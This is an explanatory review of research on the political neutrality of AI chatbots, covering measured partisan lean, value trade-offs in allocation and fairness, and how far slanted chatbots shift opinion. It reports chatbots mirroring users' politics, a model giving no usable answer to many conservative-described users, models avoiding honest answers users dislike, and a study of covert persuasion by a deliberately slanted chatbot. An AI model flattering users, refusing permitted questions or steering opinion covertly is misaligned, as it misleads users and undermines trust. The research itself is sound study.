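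The researchers also described the user to each model. Answers to users described as liberal and those described as conservative differed by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (an open Qwen model). The user's race, gender, age and education made very little difference.

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) preceded each question with four other political questions whose answers came either all from the left or all from the right. Larger and newer models extended the pattern to unrelated subjects, especially economic freedom. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most of the models in their first round moved in unexpected directions, which is another sign that the form of a question can matter as much as its content.

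To study how much of this happens to real users, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory show how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to 3 (favouring the Republicans).

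Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory made a small difference. It moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and the Princeton team says the numbers may change.

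The effect is tiny compared with the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, probably mostly because the methods differed. Their models had to pick an option right after reading a declaration of party loyalty, whereas ChatGPT wrote full answers, and its memory of a typical user may contain nothing about politics. The Princeton result is the better guide to what users see now, while the laboratory results show what could happen if people tell their chatbots more about themselves. Even the audit with memory switched off may understate personalisation, because a model often still has access to the user's name and rough location.

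### Whether mirroring each user is neutral

A chatbot that agrees with everybody favours no party, and it applies the same rule to every user. It would also do very well in some tests. Suppose it gives left-wing users answers that score −2 and right-wing users answers that score 2. Its average is 0, the same as that of a chatbot that gives everyone balanced answers. To tell them apart, testers have to report two numbers. If L is the average score of answers to left-wing users and R the average for right-wing users,

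lean = (L + R) / 2

mirroring = R − L

The balanced chatbot scores 0 on both, while the agreeable one scores 0 and 4. Splitting Törnberg and Schimmel's results this way shows a smaller lean and a very large amount of mirroring. Midway between its results under the two partisan introductions, each model was closer to the Democrats on 50 to 68 percent of the questions, compared with 70 to 77 percent by default.

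Mirroring users' views fails the people neutrality is supposed to serve. Fisher and colleagues argued for neutrality partly because a chatbot shouldn't settle for its users a question on which informed people disagree. A chatbot that mirrors its users settles the question for each of them in favour of what they already thought. In the city debating a rent cap, it would tell 500 tenants that the cap is wise and 100 landlords that it is ruinous, and nobody would hear the strongest argument against their own view.

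Some adaptation is harmless. A landlord and a tenant who ask how a rent cap will affect them should get different answers, because it will affect them differently. OpenAI reasonably says that its models may match a user's tone, but that the reasoning, facts and range of views should stay the same. Writing a one-sided letter on request is also different from mirroring the user's views, because the user knowingly asked for one side.

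Models also don't mirror all users equally. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included a description of the user in their questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 percent of them, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. A model that agrees with some users but gives others no usable answer is not applying the same rule to everyone.

In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's surveys, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters saw as unslanted. This finding weakens one possible defense of mirroring, that people want it, and supports equal approval by both sides as a design target. It may not settle what people enjoy in practice, because someone who would mark down a flattering answer in a survey may still like one in a private conversation.

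### Where the centre is

Even without mirroring, researchers would still have to decide where the political center is. In an earlier American version of the Swedish study, Röttger and colleagues found all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. On similar tasks in Sweden, the models were near the middle. Bruinsma and colleagues think this is partly because Swedish politics is further to the left on issues such as tax and welfare. The models' measured lean could therefore differ between the two countries even if their views changed little.

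The centre can also move in the other direction. One of the Swedish proposals was to introduce a third legal gender. Grok's texts scored −0.459, mildly against, while those of the other five models averaged 0.827 in favour. Sweden's main centre-left party, the Social Democrats, strongly opposes the proposal, as do three of the parties to its right. Grok was therefore closer to the Social Democrats than the other five models were, although an American might take the five models' position for ordinary centre-left opinion.

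The language of the question also changes the result. Barmettler asked the models about each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 98 percent of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50 percent. A Swiss company that used Mistral's model would in effect give its German- and French-speaking customers different political advice.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, rather than using a fixed scale. In a new conversation, each model then judged how favourable its own description had been. Asking for descriptions resembles ordinary use, since people often ask who somebody is, and it involves no political question that a model could avoid answering.

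Buyl and colleagues found that the largest difference between models ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. A model's origin and the language it answered in both affected its position. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians, and Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet and North Korean leaders. Western models were relatively critical of figures the researchers had tagged with Marxism, while Russian models were relatively favourable to them. Models answering in Arabic, regardless of origin, were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets. The researchers decline to say which models are neutral because they doubt that ideological neutrality is a coherent idea.

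### Hayek and Marx on a two-party scale

Differences over Marxism and free markets showed up in that study because the researchers had tags for them. They would barely show on a scale from Democrat to Republican. If, for example, 12 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans told a survey that the state should take over all large companies, the parties would differ by only 8 percentage points. The question would probably not make a list of the most partisan ones, even though it is the one on which Hayek and Marx disagreed most.

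Even if the question were on the list, the scale would show only which party a model is closer to. A Marxist model that always says yes is 88 points from the Democrats and 96 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. A model that says yes 12 percent of the time, exactly as the Democrats do, gets the same result.

Other scales do somewhat better. Sweden's eight parties include a socialist one, and Bianchi and colleagues measure economic freedom on a separate axis, with questions such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. Hayek's followers would score high on this axis, but Marxists, social democrats and nationalists who want tariffs could all score low for very different reasons.

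Hayek and Marx differ in the reasons they give for low wages in a poor region. One chatbot might attribute the low wages to a housing shortage that keeps workers from moving to the cities, another to employers who can always hire someone more desperate. If neither recommends a policy, a stance classifier will probably label both answers neutral.

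## Value trade-offs in answers that look non-political

Many answers that a stance classifier would label neutral still put one value ahead of another. Suppose a user asks whether to take in a father who can no longer live alone or find him a care home. If the chatbot mostly discusses the user's career and freedom, it puts liberty ahead of a traditional duty to family. It reverses that order if it mostly discusses what children owe their parents. A chatbot that refuses to help identify wild mushrooms puts safety ahead of the user's freedom to take a risk.

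None of these answers helps a political party, and a developer can probably keep a chatbot out of party politics fairly well. But a system that recommends, allocates or refuses things has to rank values such as liberty, equality, efficiency, safety and tradition, and much of politics is disagreement about how to rank them.

### Adding up two incomes

Suppose a council officer asks an AI system which of two policies is better for two residents. Policy A gives them incomes of 10 and 100, and policy B gives them 20 and 70. If the system adds the incomes, A scores higher, 110 to 90. If it adds their natural logarithms, B scores higher, 7.24 to 6.91. Economists often use logarithms so that doubling an income counts the same for everyone, whether from 10 to 20 or from 50 to 100.

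Both methods are special cases of a formula named after the British economist Anthony Atkinson. It gives each income x the score

x^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

and adds the scores. The number ε is called inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the formula is a plain sum, and at ε = 1 the logarithm takes its place. An extra unit of income for someone who has 10 counts 10^ε times as much as one for someone who has 100, so the two count equally at ε = 0, while at ε = 1 the poorer person's counts ten times as much.

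The table converts each total back into an income. If both residents had that income, the formula would score the result the same as the policy.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 55.0 | 45.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 41.2 | A |
| 0.62 | 40.4 | 40.3 | A |
| 0.63 | 40.1 | 40.2 | B |
| 1 (logarithms) | 31.6 | 37.4 | B |
| 2 | 18.2 | 31.1 | B |

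The ranking flips between ε = 0.62 and ε = 0.63, although the residents and the policies are the same. As ε grows without limit, only the poorer resident's income matters, and B ranks higher, by 20 to 10.

Choosing zero is a political choice, even though a plain sum seems to leave the weights out. It gives a rich person's extra pound the same weight as a poor person's, and people disagree about whether to do that. Research on how much satisfaction people get from extra money is relevant, but it can't show how much priority the worse-off deserve, or whether a government may take 30 from one person to give another 10.

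Asking people doesn't produce a single figure for inequality aversion either. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimates it for 246 parents from how they divided resources between two children. About 11 percent maximised the children's combined payoff, 13 percent did the best they could for the worse-off child, and the rest fell in between. A developer could use the average, but that would mean deciding to settle the question by averaging people's views.

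A follower of Hayek might reject the formula because it depends only on the incomes people end up with, not on the rules under which they earned them. A Marxist might ask who owns the businesses that pay the two residents. A system that uses the formula with any value of ε sets both objections aside.

### Two standards of equal treatment

Neutrality of treatment requires applying the same standard to everyone. It can still involve such choices, because two standards can conflict even when each could reasonably count as equal treatment.

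Take a program that labels defendants as high or low risk. One standard is that the label should mean the same thing in every group, so that the same share of those labelled high-risk go on to reoffend. Another is that mistakes should be equally common in every group, both among people who will reoffend and among people who won't. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 out of 100 in another.

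| | Group 1 | Group 2, label means the same | Group 2, errors equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 30 | 38 |
| Labelled high-risk and will reoffend | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Labelled high-risk but won't reoffend | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20% | 8.6% | 20% |

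In the middle column, a high-risk label is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, but harmless people in group 1 are more than twice as likely to get one as harmless people in group 2. In the last column, eight more harmless people in group 2 are labelled high-risk. This removes the difference, but the label is no longer equally reliable in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict:

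FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who will reoffend (its base rate), PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are right, FNR is the share of reoffenders the program misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly labels. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the program makes no mistakes.

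The equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, a program used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they argued about, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova shows that, given that difference, a program that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

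*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. The first condition is that scores are accurate within each group, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent reoffend. The other two are that the groups have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases.

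How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the gap. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research in which programs, especially more accurate ones, could often come close to meeting several standards at once if small violations were allowed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that some rules can satisfy both standards in the COMPAS dispute if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. A court can also equalise the errors by using a different cut-off for each group, but then two defendants with the same score may get different labels because of their group.

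*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the standard to the decision. When a judge decides whether to detain someone, wrongly labelling a harmless person as dangerous is the serious error, while in medical screening, missing a patient may be worse. This advice is sensible, but it requires deciding which mistake is worse, and a defendant and a crime victim may disagree. A bank that asks a chatbot for a fair way to screen loan applicants will get one of these standards, probably without hearing about the other.

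### What models put first when they allocate or refuse

Researchers have also studied which values models prioritise when nobody tells them which to favour. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates the choice with two people and three objects. The first person values the objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the first person the first and third objects produces the highest total, 80 + 40 = 120. Giving the first person only the first object and the second person the other two yields 45 and 65, the best result for whoever is worse off. Giving the first person the third object and the second person the first makes them equal at 35 each, but requires throwing the second object away.

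Researchers gave four models from 2024 ten problems about dividing resources, which people had answered in earlier studies. People often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did unless it had some other advantage, and they more often chose divisions in which nobody would want to swap with anyone else. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a list instead of working out their own division, both consistently chose the equal one. Finding an equal division takes more arithmetic than recognising one, so the first result may partly reflect ability rather than values.

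The same doubt applies to *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025). Shi, Ma and colleagues had 20 models hand out tasks to twelve less capable models, and concluded that most favour efficiency over equality by default. GPT-5-High scored 44 for efficiency and 0.415 for equality, where 1 means equal shares. A simple rule that always gave the next task to whichever model had received the fewest scored 39 for efficiency and 0.959 for equality, while a rule designed for efficiency scored 122 for efficiency. GPT-5-High therefore gave up most of the equality for very little extra efficiency, which looks more like poor judgement than a utilitarian conviction. The ranking also depends on a value judgement, because it multiplies equality by efficiency, and a different formula would produce a different winner.

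A national budget is closer to ordinary politics. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions and older people about 15 percent in Spain and 14 percent in Germany, compared with 40 to 45 percent in real European budgets. They gave housing about four times its real share. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models' list included education and the environment, which account for little of the reference budget. The prompt for Spain also mentioned a housing crisis. Still, a government that cut pensions even half as far would cause an uproar, and the models proposed it as "a public policy expert", without mentioning parties. Existing budgets are not neutral either, since they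 reflect decades of promises to voters.

Refusals involve similar rankings. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. A model that writes it puts creative freedom ahead of moral instruction, and one that refuses or adds a lesson does the reverse. Another user, about to face a company's board, wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

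Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult, the figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. But written guidance evidently doesn't settle these cases. OpenAI's models often disagreed, and three AI judges who checked their answers against the company's Model Spec agreed only moderately about which ones complied.

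### Rankings inferred from many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover a model's overall ranking of values from a large number of small choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The only permitted answers were "A" and "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their formula, the probability of choosing x over y is

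P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ measures how much the score varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50 percent and larger differences into probabilities closer to 0 or 100.

If a model chose haphazardly, no set of scores would predict its choices well. The scores predicted choices better for more capable models. Circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 percent in the largest models. When the outcomes were 150 American policy proposals, the models ranked them very similarly, which fits earlier reports that most models lean left.

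In the best-known result, GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve a ln N + b to the score for saving N lives there. They then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that the method forced GPT-4o to choose. Its researchers repeated the comparison of countries with a scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed it, a ranking appeared again. Röttger and colleagues found the same problem with the Political Compass. Training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer while leaving an underlying preference in place, but the forced choices can't distinguish such a preference from a habit of breaking ties in a particular way.

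The calculation can also make a slight preference look large. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b values. If d is 0.23, one life in the favoured country equals about 1.26 lives in the other when a is 1, and about 10 when a is 0.1. A model has a small a if its answers change little when a question mentions 100 lives instead of 10. Such a model will appear to value nationalities very unequally even if its answers only slightly favour one.

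Newer studies have found the same consistency but cast doubt on what it means. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the method to seven newer models, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then told the models that if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. If the scores measured something that motivates a model, it should have written better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the version written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent.

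In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. More capable models again chose more consistently. They also avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgement or whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The researchers had to correct for position, because several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measures how cues in a prompt shift the implied exchange rates, including in emergency triage and visa decisions.

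The evidence therefore supports the view that models rank options consistently within a given test, but not that a fixed set of values guides everything they do. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. For some purposes, though, the choices matter by themselves. If a hospital used a model to decide whom to treat first, a consistent tie-break in favour of one nationality would be a concern, whether or not the same model writes better essays for Japan.

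### Market economist or interventionist?

A recommendation depends on predictions as well as values. Someone who wants to help low-paid workers still needs to know whether a higher minimum wage will put them out of work. A political slant in such predictions would be harder to notice than one in opinions, because users may read the predictions as a summary of the research.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of whether models reason more like market economists or interventionists. The study started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating how one thing affected another in a particular setting. Four language models, which were not shown the result, labeled each finding with the effect a supporter of markets would expect and the effect a supporter of government intervention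 would expect. A finding counted as contested if the majority labels for the two sides differed. The effect of minimum wages on employment is a typical contested case, while both sides expect an oil price shock to raise inflation.

This left 1,056 contested findings. In 878 of them, the published result matched what one side expected, with 507 matching the interventionists and 371 the supporters of markets. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 94 percent of them and the other 98 percent. Both could see the existing labels, which made this an easier test than assigning their own.

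The researchers then described the setting of each study to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, and asked whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed.

| Average | Right when interventionists were right | Right when supporters of markets were right | Gap in points | Excess of interventionist errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 | 2.3 |
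| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 | 7.3 |

The last column is the number of errors that matched the interventionists' expectation minus the number that matched the other side's, per 100 errors. Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the interventionists were right. The gap was largest in health care, at 20.2 points, and almost absent in trade, at 1.0. The gap remained when Lee and colleagues reworded the prompt, and when they compared equal numbers of findings of similar difficulty. Showing a model one worked example didn't reliably remove it.

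The accuracy gap isn't good evidence of bias by itself, because the published results favoured the interventionists 57.7 percent of the time, and a model that guessed in line with that rate would show a similar gap. If a model had the right answer to 30 percent of the questions and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7 percent of the time, it would score 30 + 0.7 × 57.7, or about 70.4 percent, when the interventionists were right, and 30 + 0.7 × 42.3, or about 59.6 percent, when they were wrong. (This simplified model never answers "absent" or "mixed" when guessing.) The 20 models averaged 70.3 and 59.8 percent. Balancing the two sets of findings for difficulty doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model has no information about the balancing and would still guess the same way.

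The direction of the errors is a better measure, since the imaginary model's mistakes would split evenly between the two sides. The real models' mistakes leaned towards intervention, but only by about 4 in every 100 on average. The excess was 16.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 14.5 for Grok 3-mini. Some of the newer models leaned the other way, with −7.3 for Gemini 3 Flash and −10.2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

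Post-training seems to have added most of the lean in the two models the researchers could check. The excess rose from 1.9 in the base version of Qwen3 8B to 16.9 in the finished version, and from −2.0 to 9.6 in Qwen3 14B.

The published results may not be a neutral standard, because economists choose which effects to study and journals choose which findings to print. Like a two-party scale, the test also can't identify a Marxist model, because it defines an interventionist as someone who favours redistribution, regulation and social insurance within a market economy.

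### Leaving the weight to the user

The best defense of an apolitical AI is that a system can describe a trade-off without resolving it. It could tell the council officer that policy B gives the poorer resident 10 more and the richer one 30 less, so B is better if the first change matters more than the second. The system doesn't have to choose a value of ε to say this. The answer is also more useful than a bare recommendation, because the officer can see what the choice depends on.

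Leaving the weight to the user works well when users are deciding about their own lives, have time to think and face only a few options, like the person with the ageing father. It also works for officials who have the authority to choose the weight and must answer to voters for it. It is less convincing for a bank choosing a lending rule, because the bank would choose the weight while the applicants bear most of the consequences.

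Even a careful description can mislead if its predictions favor one side. If a chatbot wrongly says that a minimum wage will not reduce employment, the user will not see the trade-off between pay and jobs. The chatbot must also choose which trade-offs to mention. An answer about moving a father into a care home could cover the user's career, the father's wishes, the cost, the effect on a sister who lives nearby and the care workers' wages, but a short answer will leave most of these out.

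A system that acts for its users faces many more such decisions. A program that books travel, for example, has to decide whether avoiding an hour's delay is worth another $40. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) finds that models price an hour's delay differently across countries, and notes that there is no consensus on what would be fair. A price based on local wages counts an hour of a Norwegian's time for more than an hour of a Kenyan's, while a single worldwide price would be far above what many people earn in an hour or far below what others would pay. The program could ask each user, but few people want to answer a long list of questions about their values before booking a flight.

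A model could instead estimate how much weight the user gives each value. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models judge how much a person would pay for various things. The answers contradicted one another too much for any single set of preferences to explain them. Asking users to choose between pairs of options has problems too. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that people with conflicting priorities may give distorted answers when they have to pick one, and that letting them say they are undecided can help. Even clearly stated weights may not be enough, since Hosseini and Khanna told models to favor a particular kind of fairness and the models didn't consistently do so.

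If a chatbot let each user decide how much danger is acceptable before it refused a request, it would still be ranking values, because it would be choosing freedom over safety on behalf of everyone the user might harm.

In other cases, such as ambulance dispatch, software can't wait for the patients to agree on how to balance speed against equality. If its makers tell it to minimise the average waiting time, they in effect set inequality aversion to zero, and people in remote villages will wait longer.

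## Practical substitutes for full neutrality

Even if an AI system has to rank values, its developer can limit how much those rankings influence people who never agreed to them. The more a slanted chatbot changes its users' minds, the more effort this is worth.

### How far slanted AI shifts opinion

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports sizeable effects from an early experiment. In it, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly told to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats on average took 5.7 percentage points from education and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked with the liberal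 version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society.

Later experiments were larger, and in most of them researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes six-minute conversations in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that,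 among almost 77,000 people in the UK, arguments full of factual claims were the most persuasive but tended to become less accurate as the chatbots added more claims.

A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone may have much less effect on people's views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that when voters discussed a policy with a model the researchers had steered, it moved them 3.5 points towards its position. The researchers detected no effect when the same models conversed naturally.

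*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a company could do in secret. The researchers built their own chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

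The eight weeks of covert slant moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale combining three questions, the covert slant had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The slanted chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention. But rarity can't explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who received the message was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Users rated the slanted version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

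These results make a secret campaign on one issue look unpromising. But a lean that comes from training could affect every political answer, including answers to users who ask directly. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so their experiment doesn't measure this. They also cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics or social issues. The effect is therefore probably small for most users, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to nationalise an industry and gets a one-sided case is having a conversation closer to the one that moved people by 21 points.

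### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

The eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose work at three levels: a single answer, a whole AI system, and all the systems people can choose from. For each technique, the table gives an invented response to a user who asks, "Should the government nationalise the water companies?"

| Level | Technique | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
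| Answer | Refusal | "I can't discuss that." | The user learns nothing |
| Answer | Avoidance | A definition of nationalisation | The question goes unanswered |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The cases for public ownership, private ownership and stricter regulation | Length, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | "Yes", with a note that this is a left-wing position | The one-sided argument can still persuade |
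| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everybody else | No tailoring to the user's situation |
| System | Reflective neutrality | "Yes" for a socialist, "no" for a free-marketeer | Users hear their own views back |
| System | System transparency | An answer that may lean, from a chatbot whose maker has published its lean | The lean remains |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | "Yes" from one company's chatbot, "no" from another's | Users have to compare, and may just be confused |

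Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control. Uniform neutrality meets four of the five criteria, failing only on control, and each of the others meets three. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and the high score for uniform neutrality is generous, because a chatbot that recommends nationalisation to everyone who asks is perfectly uniform. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that individual answers may still be biased.

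*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a system seldom refuses and takes no partisan position but still treats users differently according to their politics. A developer therefore needs one technique for individual answers and another for the whole system. Reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality work well together, since every user could get the same three cases about the water companies. Reflective neutrality, by contrast, amounts to mirroring each user's politics.

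The two kinds of transparency help users account for a chatbot's political lean, as readers do with a newspaper whose politics they know, but they don't make the chatbot any more neutral.

Developers can also match the technique to the question. Fisher and colleagues suggest a decision tree in which a chatbot answers directly when someone asks where to vote, refuses harmful requests, and gives several viewpoints on matters of opinion. According to rough labels assigned by GPT-4o itself, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent. Stanford HAI reports that, among ten models, those with openly available parameters showed more political bias overall.

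### Maximum equal approval

Reasonable pluralism doesn't say how to tell whether an answer presents each view fairly. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes asking the people who hold the views. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, sets two conditions for an answer to a controversial question:

- As many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their view.
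- The same percentage of each side says so.

Stray models maximum equal approval on Wikipedia's policy of writing articles that the main parties to a dispute can accept as accurate accounts of their positions. People can approve of an answer that isn't the one they wanted, as long as it represents their view fairly among others.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Answer about the water companies | Supporters of nationalisation who approve | Opponents who approve |
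|---|---|---|
| Argues for nationalisation | 80% | 40% |
| Declines to discuss it | 30% | 30% |
| Sets out both cases | 60% | 60% |

The first and third answers have the same average approval, but the third ranks higher because both sides approve of it equally. The refusal also gets equal approval from both sides, but it ranks lower because both sides prefer the third answer.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a procedure. First discard every answer that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers left over form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then choose the one with the smallest gap

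|s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

The procedure can give up a lot of approval on one side for a small gain on the other. Suppose a fourth answer wins approval from 78 percent of supporters and 58 percent of opponents. It stays on the frontier because supporters like it better than the third answer. The rule still selects the answer with 60 percent from each side, which lowers approval by 18 points among supporters and raises it by 2 among opponents. A developer who uses the rule puts equality between the sides ahead of total approval, much like someone who ranks income distributions with a high aversion to inequality.

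Stray rejects a simpler rule, that a chatbot should never change anyone's political opinions, because such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change a user's mind. In one experiment that Stray describes, talking with chatbots made people up to two points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. That shift is acceptable if the chatbots caused it with better arguments, but not if they caused it by leaving out important facts.

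Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American issues that are mainly about values, such as abortion and gun control. They took questions from Reddit and produced eight answers to each. 7,434 people rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval for some of these answers, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
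|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The answer with a paragraph for each side came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues. Each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that agreed with them. Approval of Grok's usual answers was almost as even but lower on both sides, which is why the definition requires high approval as well as equal approval. Some issues were harder than average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the answer included the other side's view as well as their own.

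This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree about a policy can agree on what a fair answer looks like. It doesn't show that they would choose a fair answer over others, because participants rated each answer separately.

### Who counts as a side

Surveys can measure approval only after someone has decided whose approval counts. On nationalisation, the groups might be supporters and opponents, or there might be a third group that wants private companies under stricter rules. Stray suggests finding the groups in data, for instance by looking for clusters of people who answer many questions alike. This makes the choice less arbitrary but gives campaigners a reason to plant text on the web that makes their position look more popular than it is.

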